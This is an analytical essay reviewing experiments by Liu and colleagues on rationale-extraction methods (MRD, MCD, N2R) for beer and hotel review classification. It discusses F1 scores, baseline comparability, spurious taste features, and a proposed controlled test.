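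The independence assumption may matter less in practice than in theory. The method still reached 88.6% in a second synthetic test where the stable feature directly influenced the unstable one, violating the assumption. Its other tests used images, not text, and on Camelyon17, a medical dataset, it did no better than other well-tuned methods. The method also can't learn from a feature like balanced negation, whose relation to the label appears only in combination with other features.

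A classifier that adapts to taste remarks in this way would also need to include them in its rationale. A rationale from MRD with only appearance words would describe how the beer looks reasonably well but omit some of the words that produced the prediction.

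## How well the noise-based criterion works in experiments

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested MRD on six tasks. Three use beer reviews from BeerAdvocate and ask whether the rating for appearance, aroma or palate is good. The other three ask the same about the location, service or cleanliness of hotels. For the beer tasks, they used the full collection, in which the ratings are strongly correlated, rather than the subset that Lei and colleagues had chosen to weaken the correlations. Good ratings far outnumber bad ones in the full collection (202,385 to 12,897 for appearance), so Liu and colleagues drew a balanced sample for training.

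For each task they trained extractors to select about 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, which makes 18 settings in total. They averaged the results over five random seeds. Most of the networks were GRUs, a fairly small kind of network that processes a text one word at a time.

### Measuring overlap with F1

People had marked the relevant words in the test reviews, and the F1 score measures how well an extractor's selection matches their marking. Suppose they marked all eight words of "Pours a clear amber with a lasting head", and an extractor selects "clear amber", "lasting head" and "honey". Four of its five words are marked, so its precision is 0.8. It found four of the eight marked words, so its recall is 0.5. F1 combines the two:

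F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.615

Researchers usually multiply this by 100 and report 61.5. Selecting "bottle" instead of "honey" would give the same score.

The highest possible F1 depends on the length of the rationale. People marked 18.5% of the words in the appearance test reviews, so a perfect extractor that selects 10% of the words still misses almost half of the marked words, and its F1 is 70.2. At 30%, it has to include unmarked words, and the maximum is 76.3. For hotel cleanliness, people marked only 8.9% of the words, and the maximum at 10% is 94.2. The low cleanliness scores below are therefore due to many wrong choices by the extractor. For hotel location, people marked 8.5% of the words, and the maximum at 30% is only 44.2, so scores there are low even for an extractor that finds nearly all the marked words.

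### The scores

The table gives F1 for six of the 18 settings. MMI here is Lei and colleagues' method without any penalty for spurious features, and NIR is a 2023 method that adds noise to the selected words during training.

| Task and length | MMI | INVRAT | Inter_RAT | NIR | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance, 10% | 60.0 | 36.2 | 54.6 | 59.2 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Beer appearance, 30% | 70.3 | 53.4 | 60.8 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
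| Beer aroma, 10% | 43.5 | 40.1 | 51.1 | 57.2 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Beer palate, 10% | 52.4 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 23.1 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Hotel location, 30% | 28.2 | not tested | 28.1 | 19.2 | 34.8 | 39.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness, 10% | 35.6 | not tested | 33.4 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

MRD had the highest F1 in 17 of the 18 settings. The exception is hotel cleanliness at 10%, where NIR scored higher, although Liu and colleagues print MRD's score in bold as the best. MRD beat MCD, usually the second-best method, in every setting, but by less than 2 points in 11 of them. The largest gain was 10.4 points, for palate at 10%. Both methods had a standard deviation of 1.9 there, so the choice of random seeds is unlikely to explain the gain.

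Some of the smaller gains come from differences in the share of words selected, because training keeps that share only roughly at its target. For appearance at the 10% target, MRD selected 10.0% of the words with a precision of 93.6%, while MCD selected 9.5% with a precision of 94.2%. If MCD had selected 10.0% with the same precision, its F1 would have been 66.1, slightly above MRD's. The same correction for palate reduces MRD's lead only from 10.4 points to about 9, so the difference in share explains only a small part of that gain.

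If MRD's advantage came from ignoring spurious features, it should be largest where those features best predict the label. The results don't clearly show this. Ratings are more correlated in the beer reviews than in the hotel reviews, but MRD's average lead over MCD is similar, at 2.4 points for beer and 2.2 for hotels. Without the palate result at 10%, the beer average is only 1.4.

MRD was also more reliable than MMI. For aroma at 10%, MMI had a standard deviation of 21.7, which is about what four runs in the low fifties and one near zero would produce. MRD's standard deviation never exceeded 3.7 with GRUs. This fits Liu and colleagues' argument that MRD makes causal words easier to find. However, MCD was just as stable, even though it favours taste words over words about the bottle. Both methods train the predictor on whole reviews, which may explain their stability better than MRD's treatment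 of spurious features as noise.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the GRUs with BERT for two tasks at 10%. MRD scored 54.6 for appearance and 55.1 for aroma, while causal rationalization, the best of the other methods, scored 39.0 and 49.1. This comparison leaves out MCD. Both of MRD's scores are more than 10 points lower than with GRUs, and the standard deviation for appearance was 8.8, so BERT made the method less reliable.

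### Baselines from another laboratory

INVRAT and Inter_RAT add penalties to MMI to improve it, but oddly, MMI without a penalty beat INVRAT in all nine beer settings and Inter_RAT in 14 of the 18 settings overall. Liu and colleagues present MRD's large lead over Inter_RAT as confirmation that penalties have limited value.

A more likely explanation for much of the lead on the beer tasks is that the scores come from different laboratories. Liu and colleagues copied the beer scores for INVRAT and Inter_RAT from Yue and colleagues' paper, where MMI scored only 23.6 for appearance at 10% and both penalties improved on it considerably. In the table, nominally the same method scores 60.0. That 36-point difference is more than three times MRD's largest lead over MCD, so tuning and other details of training can evidently matter more than the choice of criterion.

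This explanation doesn't cover the hotel tasks, where Liu and colleagues ran Inter_RAT themselves and it still did worse than MMI in six of nine settings. They did not test INVRAT there, because it requires a way of dividing the data into environments.

The BERT scores for causal rationalization are also copied, and they are hard to compare with MRD's. The reported F1 is 39.0, but a precision of 59.7 and a recall of 31.6 would give 41.3, so the original researchers probably averaged F1 differently. Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper on the attacker cites the same source but reports only 28.0 for causal rationalization on the same task and length, so the source presumably contains results for more than one setting.

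That 2025 paper also includes results for FR, a 2022 method in which the extractor and the predictor share part of their network. With roughly 10% of the words selected, FR scored higher than MRD for hotel location (57.1 against 54.4) and cleanliness (38.7 against 36.6), while MRD scored higher for service (46.3 against 44.8). MRD therefore had stronger competition on the hotel tasks than it appears from its own tables.

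### What overlap with human marking leaves out

The test set for beer appearance contains 923 reviews with a good rating and only 13 with a bad one, so the F1 score almost entirely measures performance on well-rated beers. An extractor that selected only taste words in all 13 negative reviews would lose about 1% of its F1, assuming those reviews are of ordinary length. The hotel test sets are balanced but contain only 200 reviews each. Running five seeds on the same 200 reviews does not show how much the scores would change with different reviews.

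F1 also treats all unmarked words alike, so it can't show whether MRD gives taste words no advantage over words about the bottle. Liu and colleagues show one example where the methods' selections differ, a review of a wheat beer with a "yellow color" and an aroma of cloves and bananas. On the appearance task, MMI selected remarks about taste, Inter_RAT selected aroma and taste, and MCD selected colour and aroma. Only MRD kept to appearance. This is encouraging, but it is a single example that the researchers chose.

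The existing data would allow a better check. Beer experts marked which aspect each sentence discusses, so anyone with the selected words could sort the errors by aspect. For palate at 10%, about 29% of the words MRD selected were not marked as palate. If MRD treats spurious features as noise, those words should fall in remarks about taste, aroma and appearance no more often than words picked at random from the text not marked as palate. A higher proportion would suggest that the extractor still tends to select spurious words.

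A good F1 doesn't establish counterfactual invariance either, because which appearance words an extractor selects can depend on the review's remarks about taste. To detect this, researchers would have to edit those remarks and rerun the extractor.

Liu and colleagues report no classification accuracy for MRD, and their test reviews come from the same collections as the training reviews. The results therefore don't show whether a classifier trained on the words MRD selects would remain accurate if taste and appearance were no longer correlated.

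### Selecting words by the size of their representation

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, identify another problem with MMI, which can arise without any spurious features. In their example, a review contains the sentence "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half is enough to predict a positive label, so after selecting one half, the extractor gains little by adding the other. In symbols, if R₁ and R₂ are the two halves,

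I(Y; R₂ | R₁) < I(Y; R₂)

This is the problem of repeated appearance remarks, which also affects MRD.

To measure the effect, they took the human-marked words from test reviews, replaced some with random words from the rest of the same review, and gave the result to a predictor already trained with MMI. Accuracy rose quickly until the share of human-marked words reached about 60%, then much more slowly. An extractor that has found most of these words therefore gains little by finding the rest.

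Their alternative is called N2R, short for "norm to rationale". The predictor's encoder turns the selected words into a list of numbers, and the extractor learns to make the norm of that list (the square root of the sum of its squares) as large as possible:

choose R to minimise −log ‖Enc(R)‖

A trained network should respond strongly to the kinds of input it has learned to use and weakly to others. In a small example from the paper, a network multiplies four input numbers by fixed weights to get three outputs. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (1, 1, 1), with a norm of 1.73, while (0, 0, 0, 1) gives (0, 0, 0), because all the weights on the fourth number are zero. In the experiment with replaced words, the norm kept rising as the share of genuine words increased, and rose faster towards the end.

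N2R does not treat spurious features as noise. If the predictor has learned to use "honey" and "malt", those words will also produce a large norm, and the extractor's objective will favor keeping them. The beer experiments don't test this weakness much, since their training sets are the same size as the subset with weakened correlations.

The table gives F1 for the GRU-based methods with rationales containing about 15% of the words. The last two rows are for Llama 3.1 8B, whose rationales had no fixed length.

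| Method | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| N2R | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| MMI and N2R together | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on labels | 60.2 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama, two examples in the prompt | 15.7 | 20.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

N2R beat MMI on all four tasks, and combining the two did better still. Liu and colleagues explain that MMI gives a stronger signal early in training, when the extractor has found few of the right words, and the norm gives a stronger one later. The result fits poorly with the paper's title, since it suggests that MMI is still useful as part of the objective.

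These tests did not include MRD. The closest comparison uses BERT with about 10% of the words selected, where N2R had F1 scores of 49.9 for appearance and 57.6 for aroma, against MRD's 54.6 and 55.1. The training data seem to differ, so neither method is clearly better. N2R's appearance score may also contain an error. Selecting 10.8% of the words with the reported precision of 79.7% should give a recall of about 46.5%, but the reported recall is 36.3%. With the higher recall, N2R's F1 for appearance would be 58.7, and it would score higher than MRD on both tasks.

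The papers on MCD, MRD, N2R and the attacker all have the same lead author, Wei Liu, and share datasets and much of their method, so they do not independently confirm one another.

### Comparison with a language model

With two examples, Llama did as well as the specialised networks on the hotel tasks but very badly on the beer tasks. For beer appearance, its precision was 15.4%, below the 18.5% expected from random selection, so something other than appearance must have influenced its selections.

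One of the published outputs suggests what that was. When prompted about a beer's appearance, Llama instead classified the overall tone of the review as positive and quoted phrases such as "nice bitter dry aftertaste", so it selected spurious features. Liu and colleagues present this output as a formatting failure and used GPT-3.5 to extract the quoted phrases, but the extracted phrases are still about taste rather than appearance.

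After Llama was fine-tuned on the labels, its precision for appearance rose to 86.3%, with a recall of 46.2%. In another published output, it selected "pours a rather crisp yellow almost orange" but left out "with a thin head", which people had marked. Its rationales were mostly correct but too short. Llama 3.1 8B was a small model even when Meta released it in 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do. A comparison with a newer model should also name the aspect clearly in the prompt and check whether the model selects text about that aspect.

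### A direct test of the equivalence

Researchers could test whether MRD treats spurious features as noise by varying the correlation between taste and appearance and seeing whether the selected words change. Comparing beer reviews with hotel reviews isn't enough, because the texts differ in many other ways.

Beer reviews with headings would make this fairly easy. The researchers would keep each appearance passage and its rating but replace the rest of the review with two passages of similar length. One is a taste passage from another review, and the other describes something unrelated to the rating, such as the bottle. They would choose the taste passages so that taste agrees with the appearance remarks in a fixed share of reviews, then build several training sets with different shares. If ratings match the appearance remarks nine times in ten, the criteria give these values in bits:

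| Taste agrees with appearance | MMI, taste | MMI, appearance | MRD, taste | MRD, appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 82% | 0.198 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 95% | 0.416 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.115 |

The bottle has a value of zero throughout. Matching the taste passages to the appearance remarks rather than to the rating matters because, if taste agreed with the rating itself in 75.6% of reviews regardless of the remarks, removing the taste passage would lose 0.07 bits, and the theory would no longer predict that MRD treats it like the bottle. The rationale must also be short enough for the appearance passage to fill it, because taste becomes valuable under MRD once the appearance remarks are gone.

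The researchers would then train MRD, MCD and MMI with the same networks on each set and count how many selected words come from the taste passage and how many from the bottle passage. MRD will probably make more mistakes at 95% than at 50%, since its signal for the appearance remarks is much weaker. If the extra mistakes are split evenly between taste and bottle words, the equivalence holds in trained networks and the search has only become harder. If they are mostly taste words, the equivalence fails in practice, perhaps because the predictor makes errors on some appearance remarks and uses taste to compensate.

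The researchers could use the same data to test whether the selected words support stable predictions. They could train a new predictor on the words MRD selects when taste and appearance agree in 82% of reviews, then test it on reviews where they agree in only 18%. A predictor given only appearance words, chosen without regard to taste, should stay at about 90% accuracy. One given only taste words would fall from 75.6% to 24.4%.
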